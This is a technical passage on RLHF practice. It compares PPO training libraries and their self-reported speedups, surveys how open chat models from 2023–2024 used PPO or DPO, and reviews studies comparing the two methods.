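These figures cover only the PPO stage, which takes most of the training time. On eight 40 GB GPUs, the 13B model took 13.6 hours to train through all three stages, including 10.8 hours for PPO. A 1.3B model took 2.2 hours in total on a single 48 GB GPU.

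The amount of training is uncertain by a factor of two. Yao and colleagues report 135 million tokens, from 131,900 prompts of 256 tokens each and an equal number of 256-token answers. But those counts give a total of only 67.5 million tokens. If the number of prompts is right, the run had about half of InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes.

The reward model in the detailed examples had only 350 million parameters, and so did the critic, which was initialized from it. This nearly halves the memory needed for a 13B policy, from 468 GB to 240 GB, and means scoring takes very little compute. The 66B run on eight GPUs must have saved memory in other ways as well, since full training would need almost 1,200 GB and the machine had 640 GB. It presumably used LoRA, which the Hybrid Engine supports.

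On one machine with eight 40 GB A100s, DeepSpeed-Chat was 6 to 19 times as fast as Colossal-AI, another open training library. It was 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as training Hugging Face models with PyTorch's standard method, which puts a full copy of the model on every GPU. Much of the gain came from faster generation.

The DeepSpeed-Chat paper doesn't discuss unstable PPO training. It offers InstructGPT's pretraining loss and moving average of the policy's weights as options. The moving average smooths out fluctuations between updates. Both options use extra memory and time, and neither corrects a reward model that scores bad answers too highly. The paper gives a sample conversation as evidence of quality, but doesn't compare the PPO model with its SFT version.

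### Separate GPUs in OpenRLHF

DeepSpeed-Chat places all four models on the same GPUs and runs them in turn. Hu and colleagues' OpenRLHF originally gave each model its own group of GPUs, so the critic, the reward model and the reference model could work at the same time. Ray, which coordinates work across machines, starts the groups and passes data between them. DeepSpeed still does the training, but vLLM, a program built for fast generation, produces the responses.

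vLLM stores the KV cache in small pages that it allocates as a response grows. A simpler program might reserve enough memory for the longest possible response and leave much of it empty. Hu and colleagues put vLLM's waste at less than 4%, which leaves room for larger batches. vLLM can also start a new response as soon as another finishes, without waiting for the rest of the batch.

Sheng and colleagues describe two drawbacks of putting the models on separate groups of GPUs. While the policy generates responses, the GPUs for the other models sit idle. The library also needs a second copy of the policy for generation and has to update it after every round of training. For a 70B policy, each update moves 140 GB and takes up to 36.4% of the iteration time.

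In their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues ran PPO on 1,024 prompts with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed-Chat, using the same hardware. OpenRLHF took 237 seconds and DeepSpeed-Chat took 855, or 3.6 times as long. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the speedup to vLLM and Ray, but their test doesn't measure the effect of each separately.

OpenRLHF has since added options, listed in its *Common CLI Options*, that let users put models on shared GPUs or generate new responses while training continues on earlier ones.

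### HybridFlow, released as verl

Sheng and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, designed HybridFlow, which is available as the open library verl. One central program controls which model runs next and where the data goes, while each model's own processes handle the computation on its GPUs. Users can therefore move a model to other GPUs by changing a setting, without rewriting the PPO code.

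PPO's four models can share or split GPUs in 15 ways. HybridFlow estimates the running time of each arrangement and picks the fastest. When the four models were the same size, sharing all the GPUs was fastest on clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs. On larger clusters, separating the models was often faster. For 13B models on 128 GPUs, the fastest arrangement used 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the critic and 16 each for the reference and reward models.

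HybridFlow also reduced the memory needed to switch the policy between training and generation. Suppose eight GPUs train a 7B policy, with 14 GB of weights, as two copies that are each split into quarters, so each GPU holds 3.5 GB. Generation is faster with larger slices, so each GPU should then hold half the model. If the GPUs were assigned slices in order, the GPU that trains the second quarter would generate with the second half, which doesn't contain that quarter, so it would need memory for both.

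HybridFlow gives each GPU the half that includes the quarter it already holds, so the GPU receives only the missing 3.5 GB. DeepSpeed-Chat's engine collects the whole model on every GPU before slicing it again, so each GPU receives 12.25 GB and briefly holds all 14 GB. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, HybridFlow's layout cut switching time by 55% on average, and by up to 89% for 70B models.

The number of slices a model is split into also affects generation speed. On 16 GPUs, a 7B policy trained in eight slices generated fastest when split into two, which reduced generation time by 60%. Using fewer slices gave no further speedup because each GPU then had to hold a larger KV cache.

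The full speed tests used Llama models from 7B to 70B on up to 128 A100s, with prompts and responses of 1,024 tokens. HybridFlow ran PPO on average 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF and 12.52 times as fast as Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner. The largest speedup in the paper, 20.57 times, is against NeMo-Aligner, and much of it is due to NeMo-Aligner's generation code lacking a KV cache, a standard technique.

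The flexible design also makes it easy to switch from PPO to another algorithm. Sheng and colleagues write the PPO loop in eight lines. To change it to ReMax, which has no critic, a user deletes the critic's lines and adds one more call to generate responses.

### Speed tests by rival developers

Nearly all these measurements come from a library's own developers:

| Who measured | Comparison | Speedup | Test |
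|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSpeed-Chat over Colossal-AI | 6 to 19 | PPO, 8 A100s |
| Hu and colleagues | OpenRLHF over DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.6 | PPO, 1,024 prompts |
| Sheng and colleagues | HybridFlow over DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.67 on average | PPO, up to 128 A100s |
| Sheng and colleagues | HybridFlow over OpenRLHF | 3.25 on average | PPO, up to 128 A100s |
| Hu and colleagues | OpenRLHF over verl | 1.22 to 1.68 | Critic-free training, 8 H200s |

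Each team found its own library faster. The results for OpenRLHF and verl don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests used different versions, hardware and algorithms. Sheng and colleagues tested OpenRLHF 0.2.5, while the OpenRLHF team tested version 0.8.5. The OpenRLHF team's test also used DAPO, which has no critic, so it doesn't show which library runs PPO faster.

Its averages are also too high. Hu and colleagues report 1.22 for the 1.5B model, 1.42 for the 7B model and 1.68 for the 14B model. They define these averages as geometric means over four response lengths, but the times in their table give 1.15, 1.18 and 1.39.

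The best-supported comparison is with DeepSpeed-Chat, since two competing teams each found it less than a third as fast as their own library, though neither had much reason to make it look good. Sheng and colleagues left out trlX and Colossal-AI's chat library because Yao and colleagues' DeepSpeed-Chat paper had reported them to be slower, but that paper's speed tests don't include trlX.

### Libraries in use in 2026

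The comparison of libraries that Hugging Face published on 31 March 2026 includes six that offer PPO:

| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | Same day |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months earlier |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | One week earlier |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | Three months earlier |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | One day earlier |
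| OAT | 218 | 600 | Three months earlier |

TRL, verl and OpenRLHF were clearly maintained. LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning tool, runs PPO through TRL. DeepSpeed-Chat's absence from the comparison suggests that few people still considered it an alternative, but it doesn't prove that development had ended. DeepSpeed itself remains in wide use, including inside OpenRLHF.

OpenRLHF has been more influential than its download count suggests. Anyscale's *open source rl libraries for llms* credits it with paving the way for many later libraries. Anyscale develops Ray, which OpenRLHF uses, so it has an interest in that history, but half of the 16 newer libraries in Hugging Face's survey also use Ray. The survey covers libraries that generate and train at the same time on separate GPUs, and most of their recent work is on methods without a critic.

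### Did cheaper runs become more reliable?

Lower costs made PPO runs easier to repeat and debug, but there is no good evidence that individual runs became less likely to fail. The speed tests measure tokens or seconds, not answer quality. Sheng and colleagues averaged their results over five iterations after ten warm-up iterations, far too few to reveal a slow collapse.

Cheaper runs help indirectly by letting a team check whether its results depend on the random seed. At $290 per run, training four 13B policies with different seeds costs $1,160. The team might find that half of them fail, as Hugging Face did with its 1B summarization models. With money for only one run, it could easily mistake a lucky result for a reliable recipe, or an unlucky one for a bug.

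Some savings may make failure more likely, since small reward models are easier to overoptimize. DeepSpeed-Chat's low prices depend partly on using a reward model with only 350 million parameters, and Hugging Face's reward models were already unreliable at 1B. Sheng and colleagues also tested a 13B policy with a 70B critic and reward model, because they expected a larger critic and reward model to give better results. By the estimate above, this setup takes six times as much memory as DeepSpeed-Chat's.

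Faster systems also brought new faults, including the mismatched probabilities described earlier. If generation continues during training, some responses come from an older version of the policy, and the library has to discard them or correct for their age. Copying the weights can also fail. OpenRLHF's troubleshooting advice covers runs in which vLLM hangs while waiting for the updated policy.

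## How many open chat projects used PPO, dropped it or never tried it?

By mid-2023, open libraries had made PPO affordable for small teams, but few open chat models used it. Of eight well-documented releases from 2023 and 2024, three used PPO against a learned reward model, all between April and July 2023. The five later releases used DPO to learn from preferences. For two of these, the developers had also tried PPO for this and preferred DPO.

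### Eight releases and their training methods

The table below counts a sample of general chat models with downloadable weights, published between December 2022 and the end of 2024, whose developers describe the last training stages in their own paper, announcement or model card. It omits models such as Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala, Dolly, ColossalChat, Beaver and Starling.

| Release | Date | Preference training | Library | Reason given or result reported |
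|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVicuna | April 2023 | PPO | trlX | The usual three-stage method |
| OpenAssistant LLaMA 30B | May 2023 | PPO | trlX | Follows InstructGPT |
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Not named | PPO was the standard method |
| Zephyr | October 2023 | DPO | TRL | No sampling during training |
| Tülu 2 | November 2023 | DPO | open-instruct | Simple to implement |
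| Mixtral Instruct | December 2023 | DPO | Not named | None |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Rejection sampling, then DPO | Not named | Less compute and better results than PPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO, then PPO on checkable answers | open-instruct | PPO on preferences averaged slightly below DPO |

Three of the eight releases used PPO on preferences, and five used DPO. Tülu 3 also used PPO, but only for answers that a program can check, so four of the eight used PPO in some form.

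Two projects, Llama 3 and Tülu 3, tried PPO on preferences and then chose DPO. The papers on Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral Instruct report no PPO run, but those projects may still have tried it, since researchers seldom publish failed runs. Between two and five of the eight projects therefore tried PPO and dropped it.

The sample also favours projects with a preference stage, which many popular chat models lacked. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) compares its model with nine other open model families and labels each by training method. Seven had only SFT: StableLM, MPT-Chat, Mistral-Instruct, Falcon-Instruct, Guanaco, Vicuna and WizardLM. The other two were Xwin-LM, which used PPO with preferences from a stronger model, and Llama 2-Chat. The paper also places Alpaca, an early Stanford model, among those that concentrated on SFT.

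Llama 2-Chat appears in both lists, so together they cover 16 releases:

| Last training on preferences | Releases | Share of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 7 | 44% |
| DPO | 5 | 31% |
| PPO | 4 | 25% |

Half of these rows use labels from a competing team, and those labels are open to dispute. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists both WizardLM and Zephyr among the models with some reinforcement learning component. Zephyr used DPO, so a model described as having "RL" or "RLHF" did not necessarily use PPO. Beaver would add a PPO case, since the Safe RLHF project behind it followed InstructGPT's procedure.

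### What the RLHF columns of an openness survey measure

In *Opening up ChatGPT*, an independent survey from June 2023, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse examined 15 alternatives to ChatGPT, looking specifically for language models with RLHF. They graded each project on 13 features, including "RLHF data" and "RLHF weights".

Both columns show whether outsiders can get the data and weights from that stage, graded as open, partly open or closed. They don't show which algorithm the developers ran. A closed grade could mean that a team ran PPO and kept the results private, or that it never ran PPO and had nothing to share.

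The survey also uses the term RLHF broadly. It discusses Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself, as synthetic data for reinforcement learning, and acknowledges that this stretches the definition. Such conversations contain no comparisons between responses, so they suit SFT better than reward model training.

Liesenfeld and colleagues found that at best half of the 15 projects, so at most seven, shared data from this stage. That figure doesn't count PPO use, but it does show that such data is scarce. They describe the shortage as a major bottleneck for smaller teams, because producing the data takes so much human labour.

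### Two community models trained with trlX

In December 2022, Hugging Face's explainer on RLHF cited no chat assistant trained with trlX. By May 2023 there were two. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, announced one of them, StableVicuna, on 28 April 2023, according to gamemakers.jp's *オープンソースのチャットAI「StableVicuna」がリリース* (2023). In its announcement, Stability AI called the model the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF and wrote that most open models skipped RLHF "because of its complexity".

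Duy Phung of CarperAI trained StableVicuna. He started from Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that others had already fine-tuned on instructions, and trained it further on three instruction datasets. He then trained a reward model on three public sets of preferences:

| Preference data | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 348,718 | 67% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 160,800 | 31% |
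| OpenAssistant Conversations | 7,213 | 1% |

The model card, CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, also lists the PPO settings, which few chat projects of the time published. Several of them come from earlier work on much shorter texts or conflict with later advice:

| Setting | StableVicuna | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| KL target and horizon | 6 and 10,000 | Same as OpenAI's 2019 code, for 24-token continuations |
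| Starting KL coefficient | 0.1 | 0.15 in the 2019 code |
| Reward scaling | None | Among the settings that mattered most in the later trlX paper |
| Reward clipping | 10 | 0.3 in PPO-max |
| Minimum length | 48 tokens | Hugging Face advised against any minimum |

A KL of 6 averages 0.25 per token over 24 tokens but only 0.02 per token over a 300-token chat answer. If the target applied to whole responses, as in the 2019 code, it kept the policy very close to the SFT model. The controller would also have reacted slowly. With the 2019 rule and StableVicuna's 128 rollouts per batch, the KL coefficient can change by at most 0.26% per batch, so doubling it takes at least about 270 batches, compared with 35 in OpenAI's program.

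The minimum length looks like the setting that produces negative KL estimates. It may have done little harm here, because Hugging Face's generation code usually counts the prompt towards the minimum. If it did so here, the setting blocked the EOS token only when the prompt and answer together were shorter than 48 tokens.

The announcement compares StableVicuna with other chatbots of similar size. This comparison tests the base model, the instruction data and PPO together, so it can't show what PPO contributed. Because of LLaMA's licence, CarperAI released only the difference between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's, and users had to add that difference to the LLaMA weights.

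#### OpenAssistant's mixed results

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to collect the human data that other open projects lacked. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 tasks, which involved writing, rating and ranking messages. The result was a public dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

The team then followed InstructGPT's three stages, with trlX for PPO and a KL penalty on each token. Unlike StableVicuna's announcement, the paper reports scores for an SFT model and a PPO model of the same size, both with 30 billion parameters:

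| Benchmark | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven language-understanding tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Elo rating, with language models as judges | 979 | 1,068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming problems solved) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 89 points means the judges would prefer the PPO model's answer about 63% of the time. The two middling results hardly differ. The drop on HumanEval could be chance, because the test has only 164 problems and the drop amounts to about eight of them.

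The PPO model's 89-point Elo lead is only weak evidence that it is a better assistant, because the Elo ratings are inconsistent with scores on OpenAI Evals. A 40-billion-parameter Falcon model whose only fine-tuning was SFT on the best-ranked conversations got an Elo rating of 1,192, above ChatGPT's 1,110, but it scored 0.26 on OpenAI Evals, where ChatGPT scored 0.87.

Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that PPO didn't bring the uniform and significant gains over SFT that OpenAI had reported. They suspect the reward model's training data is the reason. OpenAI's labelers ranked responses from its own SFT model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that people had written. During PPO, the reward model has to score the policy's text, which differs from human writing. For example, people make typing errors and large language models rarely do, so a preference for correct spelling could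 help the reward model rank volunteers' replies but be useless for choosing between two replies from the policy.

A test by Meta loosely fits this explanation. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that an OpenAssistant reward model agreed with Meta's annotators in 53.8% of helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Meta's own helpfulness model, which had the advantage of training on similar data, reached 63.2%. The OpenAssistant model in the test was built on DeBERTa, a small language model, so it may not be the one that guided the 30-billion-parameter policy.

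OpenAssistant published its trained models, including the PPO checkpoint *oasst-rlhf-2-llama-30b-7k-steps-xor* (2023), which its commit history dates to 8 May 2023. LLaMA's licence was an obstacle here too, so OpenAssistant distributed the weights in an encoded form that works only with the original LLaMA files. The paper evaluates a checkpoint labelled "rlhf-3", after 5,000 steps, whereas the May checkpoint is "rlhf-2", after 7,000. The numbering suggests that the team made several attempts before choosing a model to evaluate.

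### PPO as the last step in Llama 2-Chat

Meta had far more resources than either community project but still adopted PPO late. It trained five RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat as new preference data arrived. Up to the fourth version, the team used only rejection sampling: it sampled many answers to each prompt from the policy, selected the best according to the reward model, and fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers, as in SFT.

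Rejection sampling explores broadly by comparing many answers to the same prompt, but it draws them all from one fixed policy. In Meta's setup, PPO generated one answer per prompt and updated the policy before generating the next batch. Meta's researchers thought that repeating rejection sampling over several versions reduced this difference. After the fourth version, they applied PPO to the checkpoint from rejection sampling.

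Meta had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The PPO stage used the safety score if the prompt belonged to a set that might draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. These scores lie between 0 and 1, so the program first undid the sigmoid function that had squeezed them into that range:

$$\tilde r = \text{whiten}\!\left(\log\frac{r}{1-r}\right)$$

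This step enlarges differences near the top of the scale. For example, scores of 0.90 and 0.99 become 2.2 and 4.6. The team found the whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

Meta used the same batch size (512), minibatch size (64) and clipping range (0.2) as InstructGPT. Its KL coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter ones. PPO-max, which also normalizes its rewards, uses 0.05, so Meta's penalty was five to ten times weaker. Meta also limited drift by keeping runs to 200 to 400 iterations, and it used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

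An iteration of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a full run took between 18 and 37 hours. It would have taken much longer if Meta hadn't sped up generation. Splitting the weights across GPUs with FSDP, PyTorch's counterpart to ZeRO, had made generation about 20 times slower, so Meta gathered the weights on each machine once before generation and freed the memory afterwards, much as DeepSpeed-Chat's Hybrid Engine does.

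It is unclear how much PPO added to the final Llama 2-Chat, because the comparisons with ChatGPT reflect the whole sequence of training stages. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version, before any PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT. Human evaluators preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT.

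The failure Meta describes in most detail came from rejection sampling. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems because it was trained only on the second version's answers. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed this.

### Why Meta changed to DPO for Llama 3

A year later, Meta explored PPO but left it out because DPO "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DPO's advantage was largest on instruction-following tests such as IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, like a particular format or length.

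This is the clearest statement from any developer who shipped a PPO model and then abandoned the method, but it is very short. It includes no PPO scores or settings, so readers can't judge how much effort the developer put into tuning PPO.

Llama 3's process kept several parts of RLHF. Meta repeated it six times, and each round included these steps:

1. Collect new human preferences and train a reward model.
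2. Have the best available model write between 10 and 30 answers per prompt, and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.
3. Run SFT on those answers and other data.
4. Run DPO, mostly on the newest preference data.

That data came from the best models of the previous rounds, so the responses resembled what the current policy would write. Meta collected a new batch of comparisons every round, which gave it a weaker form of this benefit than PPO gets from fresh rollouts in every batch.

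Meta still had to generate a large number of responses, but it could do so before training, using software built only for generation. A better way of storing the KV cache more than doubled the speed of generation. PPO would have needed to alternate between generating responses with a 405-billion-parameter model and training it.

DPO also required practical know-how. PPO projects had to learn how to handle the EOS token, and Meta had a similar problem with DPO. The model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, so Meta excluded formatting tokens from the loss, including the tokens that end a response. The researchers think the problem arose because both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO pushes the probability of the same token up and down at once. They also added an SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, to stop that response's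 probability from falling.

### DPO releases with no reported PPO run

Zephyr did not use PPO, though its authors knew the method well. They include von Werra, who started TRL; Huang, who led the reproductions of OpenAI's work; and Beeching and Belkada from the StackLLaMA tutorial.

Tunstall and colleagues wanted to train Zephyr, a small chat model, without human labelling. They ran SFT on Mistral 7B using conversations written by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For every prompt, they paired the highest-rated response with one of the other three, chosen at random. They valued DPO because it needs no sampling from the policy during training. A training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

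On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2-Chat, with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86, and the PPO-trained Xwin-LM of Zephyr's size scored 6.19. The larger PPO models did better on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model: Llama 2-Chat won 92.7% of comparisons, the large Xwin-LM 95.6% and Zephyr 90.6%. These scores don't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the models also differ in size, base model and data.

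Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, followed a month later with the same preference data and essentially the same settings. Ivison and colleagues chose DPO for "the simplicity of its implementation". They were surprised that settings made for a 7-billion-parameter model also gave stable training at 70 billion parameters. Three passes over the data at the larger size took about a week on a cluster of Google's TPU chips. They had to use a very low learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$.

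| Tülu 2 model | AlpacaEval, SFT | AlpacaEval, DPO | Average over seven tests, SFT | Average over seven tests, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% | 85.1% | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| 13B | 78.9% | 89.5% | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| 70B | 86.6% | 95.1% | 73.8 | 72.1 |

DPO lowered the 70B model's average, mainly because its score on TydiQA, a test of questions in several languages, dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. But the team copied a recipe from a model a tenth of the size and got a better chat model on the first documented attempt. No PPO project discussed so far reports such an easy transfer.

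The French company Mistral AI trained Mixtral Instruct with SFT and then DPO on pairs of responses. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) gives no reason for choosing DPO. It reprints a December 2023 ranking, based on human votes, in which Mixtral Instruct was the highest-rated open-weight model, with an Elo rating of 1,121. Tülu 2's largest DPO model had 1,110 and Llama 2-Chat had 1,077.

The last two both started from Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The 33-point gap between them means voters would choose the Tülu 2 model about 55% of the time. Its developers didn't use PPO or buy human preference data, while Meta did both. This comparison shows why another team might have seen little reason to take on PPO, but it doesn't show that DPO is better, because the data differed as much as the algorithms did.

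### Know-how, compute, preference data and imitation

Lack of know-how probably kept some teams from using PPO in the first half of 2023. Stability AI said most projects stopped at SFT because of complexity, and Havrilla and colleagues describe PPO as hard to implement and scale up. Both had an interest in saying so, since Stability AI was promoting a PPO model and Havrilla and colleagues a PPO library. Still, StableVicuna's settings used values from 24-token continuations, which suggests that even the people who built trlX had little guidance for chat.

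The timing made this worse. Zheng and colleagues published their ablations in July 2023, and all three PPO releases in the sample were out by the end of that month. Hugging Face published its first list of details in October 2023 and its summarization study in March 2024. By the time teams could read how to run PPO properly, Zephyr had shown that they could do without PPO.

Lack of know-how can't explain the later choices, though. Meta had trained PPO models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Zephyr's developers maintained a PPO library. Their reason was more likely the effort PPO takes even for experts, as the StackLLaMA team's failed runs had shown.

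Compute is the reason with the most direct testimony, since Meta names it. It matters less for small models. Zephyr's DPO stage took 32 to 64 GPU-hours, and DeepSpeed-Chat's PPO stage for a 13-billion-parameter policy took 72 on similar GPUs, although with a reward model of only 350 million parameters. Either is manageable for a team that expects one run to succeed, but these single-run figures understate the compute PPO needs if the team expects to make ten runs for every usable one.

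The memory argument also depends on the critic's size. By the previous section's estimate, DPO on a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 7,300 GB, and PPO with four models of that size needs twice as much. But *Tulu 3* lists the same 8-billion-parameter reward model for Ai2's 8B, 70B and 405B releases. If the critic for the largest model also started from that reward model, PPO on checkable answers needed only about 130 GB more than DPO, or less than 2%. Generating responses with such a large policy during training still takes a lot of computation, whatever the critic's size.

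A shortage of preference data explains why many early projects had no preference stage. OpenAssistant's large volunteer effort supplied only 7,213 preference examples to StableVicuna's reward model. UltraFeedback later provided rated responses to 64,000 prompts without any human labelling. The availability of data doesn't explain why teams chose DPO over PPO, because the same preference pairs can train a reward model for PPO. Xwin-LM's developers ran PPO this way, using preferences from a stronger model. OpenAssistant's problem is more specific to PPO, because a reward model must score text that the policy has yet to write and therefore has to be trained on comparisons of similar text.

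Imitation may have been PPO's strongest competitor in 2023 because its results looked good enough. Tunstall and colleagues reported MT-Bench scores of 7.71 for WizardLM with 70 billion parameters and 7.12 for Vicuna with 33 billion, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2-Chat. They listed WizardLM and Vicuna as trained only with SFT. But in Meta's human evaluation, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat beat a Vicuna model of about the same size more than 75% of the time.

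The choice of judge could account for much of this conflict. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 as its judge, and models like Vicuna were trained on the output of OpenAI's chatbots, so GPT-4 may have favoured a familiar style. Meta selected the prompts its evaluators worked on. A small team in 2023 usually had access to GPT-4 but not to thousands of human ratings, and by GPT-4's ratings, SFT on a stronger model's answers was competitive with RLHF.

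Adding DPO after SFT then raised the chat scores of Zephyr and Tülu 2 at little cost, which weakened the case for stopping at SFT. Teams that had skipped PPO could now add a preference-training stage without learning to run it.

### After 2024

Tülu 3 documents its training more fully than any other release in the sample. Ai2 published checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage, along with the reward model, the data and the training code. Outsiders can therefore measure what each stage contributed, which they can't do with only the final weights of StableVicuna or Llama 2-Chat. Ai2 used DPO to train on preferences and reinforcement learning to train on tasks where a program can check the result, while InstructGPT's developers used PPO for both.

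For 2025 and 2026, the available evidence comes more from libraries than from models. TRL moved PPO to its experimental group, and the newer libraries concentrated on critic-free methods. These libraries support Tülu 3's training sequence with GRPO in place of PPO. But a library's list of methods shows what its developers are willing to maintain, so we still need a model's own report to know how it was trained.

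## Does well-tuned PPO beat the methods that replaced it?

Most of the open projects that trained on preferences after mid-2023 used DPO. If well-tuned PPO produces a better assistant, those projects gave up quality, partly because they lacked the know-how to tune it; otherwise, they saved money and lost little. Several teams have trained both methods from the same starting model on the same preferences. PPO usually won, but the gap varied widely, from no difference to a case where the DPO model could no longer write working code.

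### The DPO loss and its first test against PPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as PPO, a high reward minus a KL penalty. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ for that goal is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as an earlier section showed. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

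where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the reward model's pairwise loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L^{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

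DPO removes the separate reward model and the critic from the pipeline. It also removes the rollouts, because it trains only on stored pairs of responses.

The first comparison favoured DPO. On OpenAI's Reddit summarization data, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both policies started from the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model, and the researchers had hardly tuned DPO.

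*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) had no working PPO model for its dialogue experiments. A downloaded model that others had trained with trlX did not beat a smaller base model without preference training at any prompt or temperature tried. The paper therefore used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. It shaped opinion anyway, and *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites it as evidence that PPO performs worse.

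### A tie under simulated feedback

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared many more methods. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 instructions, then collected comparisons of its answers to another 10,000. To save money, they had OpenAI models imitate 13 annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, since people are inconsistent too. They also trained the more promising methods on real human comparisons. The scores show how often each model beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions:

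| Method | Simulated feedback and judges | Human feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (SFT on the best sampled answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. PPO clearly beat expert iteration, which resembles Meta's rejection sampling. Picking the best of 1,024 answers came closer to PPO, but it requires generating all 1,024 for every question a user asks.

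Dubois and colleagues found that DPO matched PPO exactly in simulation, but they didn't test it with people. They suggest that a separate reward model may be important, because two simpler methods that learn directly from preference pairs did not improve on SFT. DPO's score in the same table counts against that idea, since DPO also learns directly from pairs.

PPO needed careful implementation and tuning to reach that result. The team started from OpenAI's 2019 code and changed it to normalize advantages over the whole batch, because normalizing within each small minibatch made training unstable. They initialized the critic from the reward model and chose a KL coefficient of 0.002 for simulated preferences and 0.02 for human ones. A run lasted 390 steps, but the best PPO model in simulation came from step 40.

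We can't be sure that human judges would also rate PPO and DPO as equal. When people judged the PPO model trained on simulated feedback, it won 43% of comparisons, no better than SFT. But simulated and human feedback ranked the methods very similarly, so the tie is still some evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

### Tuning mattered more for code than for chat

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested how much PPO gains from three techniques: normalizing advantages, increasing the batch from 64 to 512 responses, and slowly updating the reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model for programming problems from APPS and CodeContests. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue, and test cases checked the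 programs.

| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, easiest problems | APPS, hardest problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO with small batches | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

(The APPS figures allow five attempts per problem and the CodeContests figures 1,000.)

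On APPS, PPO without these techniques did much worse than SFT alone. Xu and colleagues credit large batches with the greatest benefit, but normalization brought the largest gain in every column. On APPS, it recovered most of the loss, and the other two techniques then raised the model above SFT. Because they added the techniques in a fixed order, we don't know what each would contribute alone.

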